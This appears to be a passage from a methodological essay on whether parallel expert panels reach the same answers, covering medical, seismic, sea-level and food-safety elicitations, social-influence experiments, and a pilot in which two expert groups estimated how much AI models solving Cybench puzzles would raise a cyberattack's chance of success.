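Washington and colleagues (2003) added a fourth panel for each operation and conducted it entirely by mail. The mail panels differed from the others in procedure as well as membership, so this was not a pure replication. If meeting face to face had pushed the in-person panels towards an unusual verdict, the mail panel's verdict should differ from theirs.

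The kappas between the mail panel and the in-person panels were 0.57 for inappropriate heart operations, 0.76 for necessary ones and 0.70 for inappropriate hysterectomies. Among the in-person panels, they were 0.52, 0.83 and 0.51. With only one mail panel, the higher hysterectomy figure could be luck, but there is no sign that skipping the meeting did any harm.

Washington and colleagues also counted outright reversals, in which one method classed an operation as appropriate and the other classed it as inappropriate. There were only three among 636 women who had undergone a hysterectomy, and none among the heart operations. Nearly all the disagreements must therefore have been over whether to class an operation as "uncertain".

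Changing who sits on the panel can matter more. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of only ophthalmologists, a multispecialty panel that met in person, and another multispecialty panel that worked by mail. All three rated 2,894 scenarios. The researchers then matched the records of 1,020 real operations to the scenarios.

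| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed, in person | Mixed, by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real operations: appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Real operations: uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Real operations: inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Scenarios: inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

The mixed panels called at least sixteen times as many scenarios inappropriate as the ophthalmologists did. Yet the ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person classed the same share of real operations as appropriate. The 1,020 patients fell into only 259 of the scenarios, and few patients were in the disputed ones. The researchers warn that this agreement may simply reflect how little inappropriate surgery there was. Across all the scenarios, agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

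The mail panel called about as many scenarios inappropriate as the other mixed panel, but it was unsure about 26% of the real operations, compared with 7% for the other panel. With only one panel of each kind, we can't tell whether a meeting would have resolved those doubts or whether the mail panel's members were more cautious. Still, the reassuring experience with mail panels for heart surgery and hysterectomy may not apply everywhere.

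There is more evidence for the effect of specialty. Fitch and colleagues cite several studies in which panels from a single discipline approved more operations than mixed panels did. Within mixed panels, doctors who perform an operation rated it highest, doctors in related specialties rated it lower, and primary care doctors rated it lowest. Three randomly drawn panels of surgeons might therefore agree closely and still differ from any panel that included family doctors. Shekelle and colleagues used stratified sampling, which kept the mix constant, so their kappas measure how reproducible the answers are for one mix of specialties.

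### When groups can see what others think

The medical studies compare the panels' final verdicts, so they don't show whether discussion brought the panels closer together or pushed them apart. Experiments with members of the public provide better evidence on this, because researchers could recruit many groups and compare people who influenced each other with people who did not.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many as they liked and download their favourites. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 people to choose without seeing other people's choices. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Participants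 in a world could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song, but knew nothing about the other seven worlds.

To measure how much the worlds diverged, the researchers took each song's share of all downloads and calculated the average difference between pairs of worlds. Some difference was expected because the worlds contained different people, so the researchers also split the 1,400 independent participants into random halves 1,000 times and measured the same difference between the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did in both experiments. That excess is between-panel variance as defined earlier, measured on a scale that no expert study could reach.

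Songs that were popular among the independent participants rarely did very badly in any world, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. The worlds diverged more in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity, than in the first, which arranged them at random. The layout may not explain the whole change, because 74% of participants were female in the second experiment, compared with 36% in the first. The typical participant downloaded nothing, and each world recorded only about 800 to 1,000 downloads across 48 songs, so two or three early fans could give a song a visible lead.

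An observer inside one world would have seen a clear hit and might well have concluded that the song deserved its success. But musical taste has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether social influence made anyone's judgment worse.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who came to a laboratory in twelve groups of twelve. They answered six factual questions with known answers, such as how many murders the Swiss police recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw their group's average for two of the questions, everybody's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers rotated the questions among these conditions from group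 to group and did not allow the students to talk.

When students could see other people's estimates, their answers converged strongly and they became more confident, but the group's overall error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored its position from 0 (outside all twelve estimates) to 6 (between the middle two), and seeing others' estimates lowered this score by about one point. The harm was smaller for easier questions.

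A standard identity explains how a group can converge without becoming more accurate:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance within the group

Suppose the correct answer is 50% and five people say 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Their average is 60%, so the squared error of the average is 100. The variance within the group is 800, and the members' average squared error is 900. If they see each other's answers and move to 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64%, the variance falls to 8 and the members' average squared error to 108. Three of the five are now much closer to the truth and nobody is further from it. But the average is still 60%, and the correct answer is now outside the range of estimates. A decision maker who saw only the second set would have good reason to feel confident in an average that is 10 percentage points too high.

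### When small groups discuss the question

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), participants could talk to each other, unlike the students in Zurich, who saw numbers but heard no reasons. At an event in Buenos Aires, a speaker asked 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five and tried to agree on joint answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

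The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. One group's joint answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent first answers, and the average of two joint answers was no more accurate than the average of ten first answers. But the average of the joint answers from four groups, or 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Navajas and colleagues then ran the exercise with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average of four of those groups' joint answers was also more accurate than the average of the first answers from the entire Buenos Aires audience.

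Repeating the question reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions that the groups did not discuss, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement.

After discussion, members' private answers moved closer together within groups, but the group averages of those answers moved further apart. The groups had the same members before and after, so chance differences in membership can't explain the change, and the discussion is the obvious cause. When the researchers combined revised private answers, taking each one from a different group produced 26% less error on average than taking the same number from fewer, complete groups. The combined revised answers of five people from five different groups were more accurate than the combined first answers of the whole auditorium.

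Experts show signs of the same pattern. Before any feedback or discussion, the four parallel panels in *Conducting Online Expert panels* all gave the same verdict on seven of the eleven features of "continuous quality improvement". Afterwards they did so on only five, although disagreement within the panels had mostly fallen. A change of two features could easily be chance, especially as some members dropped out, but if discussion brought panels together, we would expect the number to rise.

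### How discussion can help every group and still separate them

Discussion can make groups' answers diverge even when everyone behaves reasonably, because people in a conversation rarely have equal influence. In the earlier example, five experts' private estimates have a standard deviation of 10 pp, so their plain average has a variance of 20. If one persuasive member gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.1, the variance becomes 100 × (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 40. Every group's answer still lies within the range of its members' first estimates, but the variance doubles because the answer depends more on who happened to be persuasive.

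The laboratory students gave some support to this explanation. When Navajas and colleagues asked how their groups had reached agreement, the students rated sharing arguments and reasoning together highest, at 7.7 out of 10 on average. Following whoever sounded most confident came next, at 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question. Unequal influence can help a group if the persuasive person knows something about the question. In Buenos Aires, the groups' joint answers were more accurate than the results of any of seven simple formulas applied to the members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. The joint answers were also less biased than a plain average of the members' answers, which suggests that people who understood a question were correcting a mistake that many others shared.

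Discussion can therefore reduce the error that all groups share while increasing the differences between them. If b is the shared error and V is the variance between groups, the average of k groups has an expected squared error of b² + V/k. Suppose discussion cuts the shared error from 10 pp to 5 pp but raises the variance from 20 to 95. The table gives the typical size of the error, which is the square root of that sum.

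| Groups averaged | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 pp | 11.0 pp |
| 2 | 10.5 pp | 8.5 pp |
| 4 | 10.2 pp | 7.0 pp |
| Very many | 10.0 pp | 5.0 pp |

These invented numbers reproduce the main features of the Buenos Aires result. One discussion group is no more accurate than five people who never met, but the average of four groups is more accurate than a crowd of any size that has not discussed the question. With discussion, the typical gap between two groups more than doubles, from 6.3 pp to 13.8 pp. An organiser who judged the discussions by whether two groups agreed would conclude that talking had made the estimates worse, even though the average of the groups had become much more accurate.

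The Zurich experiment fits the same formula. The students saw numbers without reasons, which gave them little chance to correct a shared mistake, so the common error barely changed. Their groups also showed no sign of drifting apart, which would have raised their average squared error unless the common error had fallen enough to compensate. When everyone moves towards the group's average, the average stays roughly where it was. In the song experiment, by contrast, each choice changed what later participants saw, so a small early lead could grow. How people influence each other may therefore matter more than how much they do.

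*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a mathematical model in which social influence pulls people's estimates together. The model reproduced the results of an earlier experiment. Whether the influence helped or harmed the group depended on how diverse and how accurate its members were at the start, and the paper concludes that asking whether social influence is good or bad in general is the wrong question.

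Discussion doesn't always divide people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises 2019 research in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarised on politically charged questions. The 2026 study uses groups of three or four human judges, partly because earlier work found benefits from collective judgment in groups that small.

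### From operations and trivia to AI risk

The medical panels had advantages that no AI-risk panel has. Their members had treated patients like those in the scenarios and could read trials of the operations, though these had gaps. Their rating scale also limited disagreement, because two medians on a scale from 1 to 9 can differ by at most eight points, and grouping the ratings into three broad verdicts hid many smaller differences. Two panels that estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand. If medical panels reach moderate kappas at best under these conditions, there is little reason to expect better from panels on AI.

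Later trials also let the medical researchers check some of the panels' verdicts. In 1984, a panel rated an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck with only one randomised trial to go on. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, these confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and refuted none. So a rating method with only moderate reproducibility can still give correct ratings in the cases that are later tested, perhaps because researchers tend to run trials on the clearer cases. Panel judgments about an AI catastrophe can't be checked in trials.

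The problem of rare categories also applies to AI panels. Heart panels that agreed on 95% of the scenarios could still differ twofold on how much surgery was inappropriate. Two AI panels could agree that dozens of possible disasters are very unlikely and still differ severalfold on the total risk, if a few scenarios that only one panel takes seriously make up most of that panel's total. Organisers who report only the percentage of questions on which panels agree will miss this difference.

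It is less clear whether the benefit of discussion carries over to AI risk. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where people can easily recognise a good answer once someone explains it. If one member remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a building of a hundred floors, the rest can see why that helps. An argument that advanced AI will resist human control can't be checked so quickly, so the most persuasive panellist may not be the best informed. Discussion might then make AI panels disagree more with one another without reducing the error they share. But AI experts can talk for days instead of one minute, and they may discover, as the drug company's specialists did, that they have been answering different questions.

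An organiser can guard against both possibilities with little extra work by splitting the experts into at least two groups and recording private estimates before the discussions. If the groups' averages are close at first and far apart afterwards, the gap comes from the discussions, and the organiser can look for the argument or person responsible. Without known answers, though, no one can tell whether the groups have become more accurate.

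Even this precaution depends on the groups being separate, and AI experts have influenced each other for years by reading the same papers and seeing each other's published estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In the terms of the song experiment, parallel panels drawn from the field are random samples from a single world. They may agree closely because the whole field has followed the few people who spoke first, and if others had spoken first, every panel might now give a different answer. Salganik and colleagues could detect this effect only because they had created eight worlds. The nearest available substitute is to put the same questions to people who have not taken part in the field's debates, although their answers may also differ because they know less about AI.

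## Rival expert assessments of earthquakes, ice sheets and food-borne disease

In the late 1980s, US nuclear regulators received two very different expert estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same reactors and had to decide what to do about them. Nobody had to act on the answers that the parallel groups gave in the experiments. The comparison is less controlled than an experiment because several things differed at once, but it shows how institutions respond when experts disagree. Later work also uncovered much of the reason for the disagreement.

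### Two estimates for the same reactors

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. One had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and the survey was reconsidering whether another could happen there or elsewhere in the region. The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, to study 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and recommended that the nuclear industry carry out an independent study. A group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to study 56 of the sites. Both organisations published their results in 1989.

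Both used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, in which experts divide a region into zones and estimate how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur in each zone. They or other specialists then estimate how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given magnitude. Analysts add up the contributions of all possible earthquakes to get the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a certain level. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that competent scientists can interpret the same records quite differently.

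According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Livermore used eleven experts on earthquake rates, who filled in questionnaires separately, and five on ground motion. EPRI organised its earthquake experts into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models. The Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* reports that some experts worked on both studies. The sites and most of the evidence were the same, but the organisers, the procedure and some of the experts were different, so this was not a replication.

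### Why the means differed more than the medians

The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order. However, a review panel of the US National Research Council reports that Livermore's estimates were consistently higher and that the mean hazards differed by orders of magnitude. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) point out in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the medians were much closer.

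Each study produced a whole distribution of possible annual probabilities for every site, reflecting both the differences between experts and each expert's own doubts. These probabilities ranged over several orders of magnitude, so the highest ones dominated the mean. If the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

In a lognormal distribution, where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is 1.6 times the median when s is 1 and 23 times the median when s is 2.5. Two panels with the same median could therefore report means that differ fourteenfold because one panel was less certain. At most sites, Livermore's mean was above its own 85th percentile, which in a lognormal distribution requires a mean at least 8.6 times the median.

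An expert who keeps the same best guess but reports more uncertainty can raise the panel's mean considerably. This matters for any risk that institutions judge by its expected damage, including AI catastrophe. The mean is still the right figure for calculating expected losses, but it depends on the part of the distribution that experts find hardest to estimate. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the Department of Energy's working group found that Livermore's mean was sensitive to values above about the 90th percentile, and it doubted that values that high were realistic.

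### Where the gap came from

Livermore compared the two studies in 1987, before either was final, and found three differences in the calculations. The analysts had used different cut-offs for excluding small earthquakes and different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil conditions. The National Research Council panel accepted that these choices accounted for the different results, but noted that this did not explain why competent analysts had made such different choices.

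One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, Expert 5, used a model that substantially raised the estimated hazard, especially at sites on rock. Analysts began to publish Livermore's results both with and without his input. He later changed his model.

The way Livermore had asked about earthquake rates was another cause. Seismologists usually describe the rate with a straight line,

log₁₀ N = a − bm

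where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. Livermore had asked the experts for a and b and for the uncertainty in each. This sounds harmless, but errors in a and b normally go together, because the line has to fit the small earthquakes that people have actually recorded.

Suppose an expert is sure that a zone has one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or more, and puts b at 0.9, give or take 0.1. Then a must be four times b, or 3.6, give or take 0.4. At magnitude 7, the expert's estimate is one earthquake in 500 years, uncertain by a factor of about 2. An analyst who treats the errors in a and b as unrelated will get the same best estimate, but with an uncertainty factor of 6.4. This assumption alone makes the mean rate of large earthquakes come out more than four times too high.

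### Asking the same experts again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, along with a few new ones, using a different method. It interviewed the earthquake experts individually and showed them how their earlier answers compared with the historical record. It then asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes, one small and one large, with a range for each. For ground motion, it held a workshop on the latest research and asked the experts how much shaking they expected at particular magnitudes and distances.

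Sobel reports that every earthquake expert became considerably less uncertain but hardly changed their preferred rates. The mean annual probability of shaking above 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, fell by a factor of 5 to 30 depending on the site. New answers about earthquake rates accounted for a factor of about 5, and new answers about ground motion accounted for a factor of 1 to 10.

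The first of these reductions is good evidence that the old questions had inflated the hazard, since the experts did not redraw their maps of the zones and mostly kept their best guesses. The second is harder to interpret because the workshop gave the experts new research as well as a new format. Livermore also knew by then that its original figures were much higher than its rival's. Experts and interviewers who know this may look harder for reasons to lower the estimates than to raise them. The closer agreement afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than two new panels would have provided.

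Agreement did improve, however. The National Research Council panel describes the remaining differences between the means as small factors, which it considered satisfactory given the uncertainties. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* found that Livermore's revised figures were still systematically higher for the rarest shaking, with an annual probability between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

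The industry had paid for the lower of the two original estimates, which could easily have made people suspicious. The regulator-funded re-elicitation moved Livermore's figures towards the industry's. This makes bias in the EPRI study a less convincing explanation for the gap, but it does not show that EPRI was right. *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues* describes faults in both studies. Livermore's experts may have expected more frequent earthquakes than history suggested, while one of EPRI's teams had not fully allowed for past earthquakes near Savannah River.

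### What the agencies did with two answers

The Department of Energy had nuclear sites to protect and could not wait for an explanation. For sites covered by both studies, its 1992 guidance let staff either keep using hazard values from an older study or start from the medians of the Livermore and EPRI studies, leaving out Livermore's Expert 5. Since a median does not reflect most of the upper tail, the department's *Seismic Hazard Position* applied a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.80 to roughly approximate the mean.

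The department defended leaving out Expert 5 by noting that, without him, its correction was closer to Livermore's draft revision for Savannah River. But the draft revision already included a change Expert 5 had made to his own model, so it was not an independent check. The department also could not have known, when the original results came out, that he would make that change.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants look for their own weaknesses to earthquakes and other external events, and it had to decide how thorough each plant's review should be. Sewell (1994) explains in *A Proposed Approach to Seismic Scope Re-Assessment* that the original categories depended on how sites compared with one another. This was sensible because the ranking was the part of the results that both studies agreed on. A regulator can use panels that disagree badly about the size of a risk if it only needs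 to know where to look first.

After the re-elicitation, the commission's staff treated Livermore's new figures as the best available information. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 94-32* (1994) notes that EPRI had not updated its study since 1986. Because the ranking of sites had barely changed, any case for lighter reviews had to rest on the absolute level of hazard. Sewell made such a case for 18 plants. A change in how Livermore questioned its experts thus led to a proposal to inspect plants less closely, although the ground beneath them had not changed.

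### The committee's rules

In 1993 the commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Some of those involved wanted the committee to settle the dispute between the two studies, but it decided to write rules for future studies instead. Budnitz and the other members concluded in 1997 that differences between such studies came mainly from procedure rather than earth science. They had not investigated past errors in detail, so this conclusion is partly a judgment based on experience, though Livermore's second round of interviews supports it.

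The committee gave every study the goal of representing "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the informed technical community would hold. "Informed" refers to what the wider community would think if all its members had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the panel. The committee therefore regarded a panel as a sample from a larger population, and experts were no longer asked only for their personal opinions.

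Someone must take responsibility for turning these opinions into a result. The committee called this person or small team the integrator, and described four levels of study:

| Level | How the integrator learns what experts think | Who evaluates the rival views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and draws on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | Also contacts experts individually | The integrator |
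| 3 | Also brings experts together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | Organises a formal panel and leads its discussions | The panel, whose judgments the integrator combines |

The committee intended the higher levels for issues that were more contentious, more complex and more important to the result. At the top level, experts first hear from proponents, who argue for particular theories. They then act as evaluators and give weights to all the credible theories, including ones they dislike. Finally, they estimate how the informed community would distribute its belief. The integrator aims to give the experts equal weight, but may depart from this if one expert's extreme view would misrepresent the community.

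In the committee's own trial workshops, requiring experts to pick a single ground-motion model made them look further apart than they were. They disagreed about which one to use, but when they could spread weights over several models, their answers were very similar. By then, however, they had also discussed the models together.

Below the top level, this approach depends on one integrator's reading of the field, and two integrators might read it differently. The committee's remedy was peer review during the study as well as at the end. Representing the community's views also cannot correct a mistake that the whole community shares. The National Research Council panel credited the committee with a procedure for getting stable results, which means they are reproducible but not necessarily correct.

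The committee also set a fairly weak test of success. It asked that separate groups following its advice produce "comparable" results, meaning results that overlapped within the broad uncertainty of such studies. Even after Livermore's revision, the 85th percentile estimate for shaking of about a quarter of g at the Arkansas plant was 80 times the 15th percentile estimate. With ranges this wide, two groups' results could overlap and still give a regulator very different mean estimates.

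Later studies have done little to test whether the rules make separate groups agree. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a new earthquake-source model for the whole region, built between 2008 and 2011 by a project working at the committee's third level. One shared model is cheaper than two and avoids a public dispute, but it leaves no second result to compare it with. *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* reports that in 2015 EPRI corrected the model's distributions of the largest possible earthquake for eight zones, after finding an error in the originals. A parallel study might have exposed the error sooner.

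### Ice sheets, six years apart

Two studies of melting ice raise a different problem, because the evidence changed between them. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked glaciologists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level. Bamber led a second elicitation, published in 2019, that used the same general method. Both teams gave more weight to experts who did well on test questions. The table shows their main estimates of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100.

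| Study | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, headline estimate | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019, warming of 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019, warming of 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Warmer oceans and melting glaciers also raise sea levels. With these included, the 2019 study's 95th percentile for sea-level rise under 5°C of warming was above 2 metres.

The 2019 figures for 2°C are within 3 cm of the 2013 headline figures, although comparing only the highest figures would suggest that experts had doubled their estimate of the worst case. The 2013 headline did not separate the same two levels of warming, so some of the apparent change comes from a difference in what the experts were asked. The shape of the distribution changed less than its size. The 95th percentile was 2.9 times the median in 2013, and in 2019 it was 3.1 times for the lower warming scenario and 3.5 times for the higher.

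New evidence could explain part of the remaining difference. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes considerable advances after 2013 in observing and modelling ice sheets, and a better understanding of how poorly the models predict. Learning that a model is unreliable can reasonably make an expert less certain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research rather than relying on a panel of this kind, also raised its figures a little. *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise* gives the IPCC's likely range for total sea-level rise by 2100 as 26 to 98 cm in the Fifth Assessment Report and 29 to 110 cm in 2019.

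New experts could also explain part of the difference, and comparing the two published results can't separate their effect from that of new evidence. The ideal test would give the 2019 experts only the evidence from 2013, but people can't forget six years of research. A more practical test would look at experts who took part in both studies. Changes in their answers would reflect new evidence or unstable opinions, while any gap in 2019 between them and the newcomers would reflect the change in membership. Organisers repeating an AI panel could make this test possible by inviting back some of the original members.

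Researchers also disagreed about how to combine the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the 2013 answers and constructed what they called a consensus distribution. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that this was just an unusual way of averaging the experts' quantiles, such as their 5th and 95th percentiles.

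Suppose one expert thinks melting ice will add between 0 and 10 cm to sea level, and another thinks between 90 and 100 cm. If an analyst averages the ends of their ranges, the result is a narrow, confident forecast of 45 to 55 cm, which both experts consider impossible. If the analyst averages their probabilities instead, half of the probability goes to each original range, which preserves the disagreement. Bamber and colleagues checked 33 expert studies and found that the first method, called quantile averaging, failed a standard test of accuracy in 18. So two teams could collect identical answers and still publish different ranges because they combined the answers differently.

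Bamber and colleagues also corrected the critics' belief that the 2013 study had weighted the experts' answers by their ratings of their own expertise. The study had collected those ratings but never used them. Anyone repeating a study from its published description could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to publish the individual answers and the code that combines them.

### Food-borne disease and 134 panels

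The World Health Organization (WHO) had too little data to work out how people around the world catch diseases from food, so in 2013 and 2014 it asked 72 experts what share of each disease came from food rather than water, air and other routes, and which foods were responsible. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes 134 panels covering different hazards and regions, averaging thirteen experts each.

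The panels shared most of their members, which makes them a weaker test of reproducibility than they first appear. The figures imply that the average expert served on about 24 panels. Only 112 panels had distinct memberships, and many of those differed by just a few people. The panels also assessed different diseases or regions, so agreement between them was not always desirable. Aspinall and colleagues therefore warn against treating them as independent experiments.

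Under the variance model, an analyst who overlooked the shared members would think the procedure was far more reliable than it was. If experts' answers to one question have a standard deviation of 10 pp, the averages of two separate panels of thirteen will typically differ by 3.9 pp, but by only 1.1 pp if the panels share twelve members. The WHO experts also worked remotely and never held full panel meetings, so the study could not show how much discussion moves one panel away from another.

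It did provide evidence about validity. Each panel answered ten to fifteen test questions with known answers, such as the average amount of lead in the blood of Nigerian children. Only four of the 72 experts passed the usual statistical test of whether the true values fell within their stated ranges often enough. In comparable studies, 29% of experts had passed. Aspinall and colleagues suggest that the remote format and the interviewers' inexperience may explain the difference.

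The panels did much better than their members. A plain average of the experts' distributions was acceptably accurate but very vague. On a scale where higher scores mean narrower ranges and a factor of two is a large difference, it scored 0.5, compared with 1.6 for the typical individual. Giving more weight to the experts who did best on the test questions raised the score to 1.1 with only a small loss of accuracy. But Aspinall and colleagues used the same test questions to choose the weights and to check the results, which makes the weighted panels look better than they would on new questions.

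The WHO study also left definitions that other researchers could use. If a cook cuts raw chicken and then uses the same knife on a salad, researchers could attribute an illness from the salad to either food. Under the WHO rule, they attribute it to the chicken, because it brought the contamination into the kitchen. Without a common rule, two panels could agree completely about how people fall ill and still report different figures for chicken and salad. A later study of three African countries, *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, adopted this rule and the same general method of elicitation. It was not a replication, because its experts assessed individual countries and the WHO's experts had assessed whole regions, where diets and kitchens may be quite different.

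## The same AI questions put to two expert groups and to language models

SaferAI ran a small pilot on cyberattacks in which two groups of security experts received the same briefing and answered the same questions in separate discussions. This design is closer to a test with parallel panels than the tournaments and surveys that supply most estimates of AI risk. The two groups nearly agreed about the effect of a weak AI model, but their estimates for a strong one differed by 34 percentage points.

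### Two groups in one workshop

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wanted to connect scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to the chance of real harm. They chose one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already tricked their way in must build and install working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%, and both groups received that figure as a baseline.

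The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. Its developers list the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which gives a rough ranking of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, then estimated the criminals' chance of success with full access to that model.

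Nine experts came to the two-hour online workshop, and two of them left halfway through. The organisers split the experts into two groups by employer rather than at random, so that colleagues were separated and each group had members from both the public and the private sector. The groups followed a fast version of the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read and make a private estimate, five to see and discuss each other's estimates, and two and a half to revise. Afterwards, the researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question. That left five people with answers to every task, three in group A and two in group B, plus two who had answered only the first two tasks.

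The table shows the average final estimates.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 pp |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 pp |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 pp |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 pp |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 pp |

The gaps average 16.6 percentage points. On the hardest task, the members of group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of group B answered 38%. The average of all five is 58%, nearly 12 percentage points below the closest individual answer.

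The disagreement looks even larger if we consider only what AI adds to the baseline. On the hardest task, group A thought the model would raise the criminals' chance of success by 47 percentage points, and group B thought the increase would be 13. A regulator estimating the extra damage from AI at this step would get a figure 3.6 times as high using group A's estimate as using group B's. If the regulator required new safeguards whenever a model raised the chance of success above 50%, group A's estimates would trigger them at the two highest difficulty levels, while group B's would not trigger them at any level.

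In most respects this was a true replication, since the groups came from one pool and shared a briefing and a procedure. But the experts were not randomly assigned to groups, and they attended an introduction and a short warm-up discussion together before they separated. One of the paper's authors was also a participant. The small number of participants is a more serious weakness.

### How much could be chance?

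An ordinary t-test on the final answers to the hardest task gives a p-value below 0.001. However, the test assumes that the five answers are independent, and the participants had been discussing the tasks in their groups for most of the workshop.

Shuffling the answers requires fewer assumptions. There are ten ways to divide five people into a group of three and a group of two, and group A gets the three highest answers in only one of them, so even a perfect separation of the groups has a one-sided p-value of 0.1. If we shuffle the first estimates for the hardest task in all ten ways, the average gap is 13 pp. The actual gap was 32.5 pp, the largest of the ten.

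Seven people answered the second task, and all four in group A gave higher estimates than all three in group B. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time (one arrangement in 35). However, this task gave the strongest evidence of disagreement among the five, and the organisers had not assigned people to groups at random. The pilot therefore gives reason to suspect that separate panels would disagree about strong AI models, but it can't be used to estimate how large the disagreement would usually be.

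### Why the groups disagreed

Group A's members argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve very hard puzzles would help them a great deal. They also thought that the hardest puzzles were close to real malware development. Group B's members argued, in effect, that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real criminals have to deal with many connected ones. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this. Harder puzzles therefore worried them only slightly more. Between the easiest and hardest tasks, group A's average rose by 43 percentage points and group B's by 11.

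This disagreement looks like a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the main question. Anyone convinced that puzzle-solving ability carries over to real attacks would have to move towards group A. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter, and think that building more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

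Ambiguous wording could have produced a similar pattern. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, and whether the model could solve the puzzle consistently or had only done so once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions. One expert might picture a model that solves the hardest puzzle once in fifty attempts, and another a model that solves it every time. They would give very different estimates even if they agreed about what each model could do for criminals. The two excluded experts show that misreadings did occur. Murray and colleagues do not report which group those two were in, so excluding them could have widened or narrowed the gap.

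The disagreement followed the boundary between the groups, which neither ambiguity nor doubts about benchmarks can explain. The organisers may have happened to put the more worried experts in group A, or the discussions may have drawn the members of each group towards a shared view. The experts' private estimates from before each discussion should help separate these explanations. For the five people who completed every task, the gaps were as follows.

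| Difficulty | Gap before discussing the task | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 5.4 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 42 minutes | 15.5 pp | 14.2 pp |
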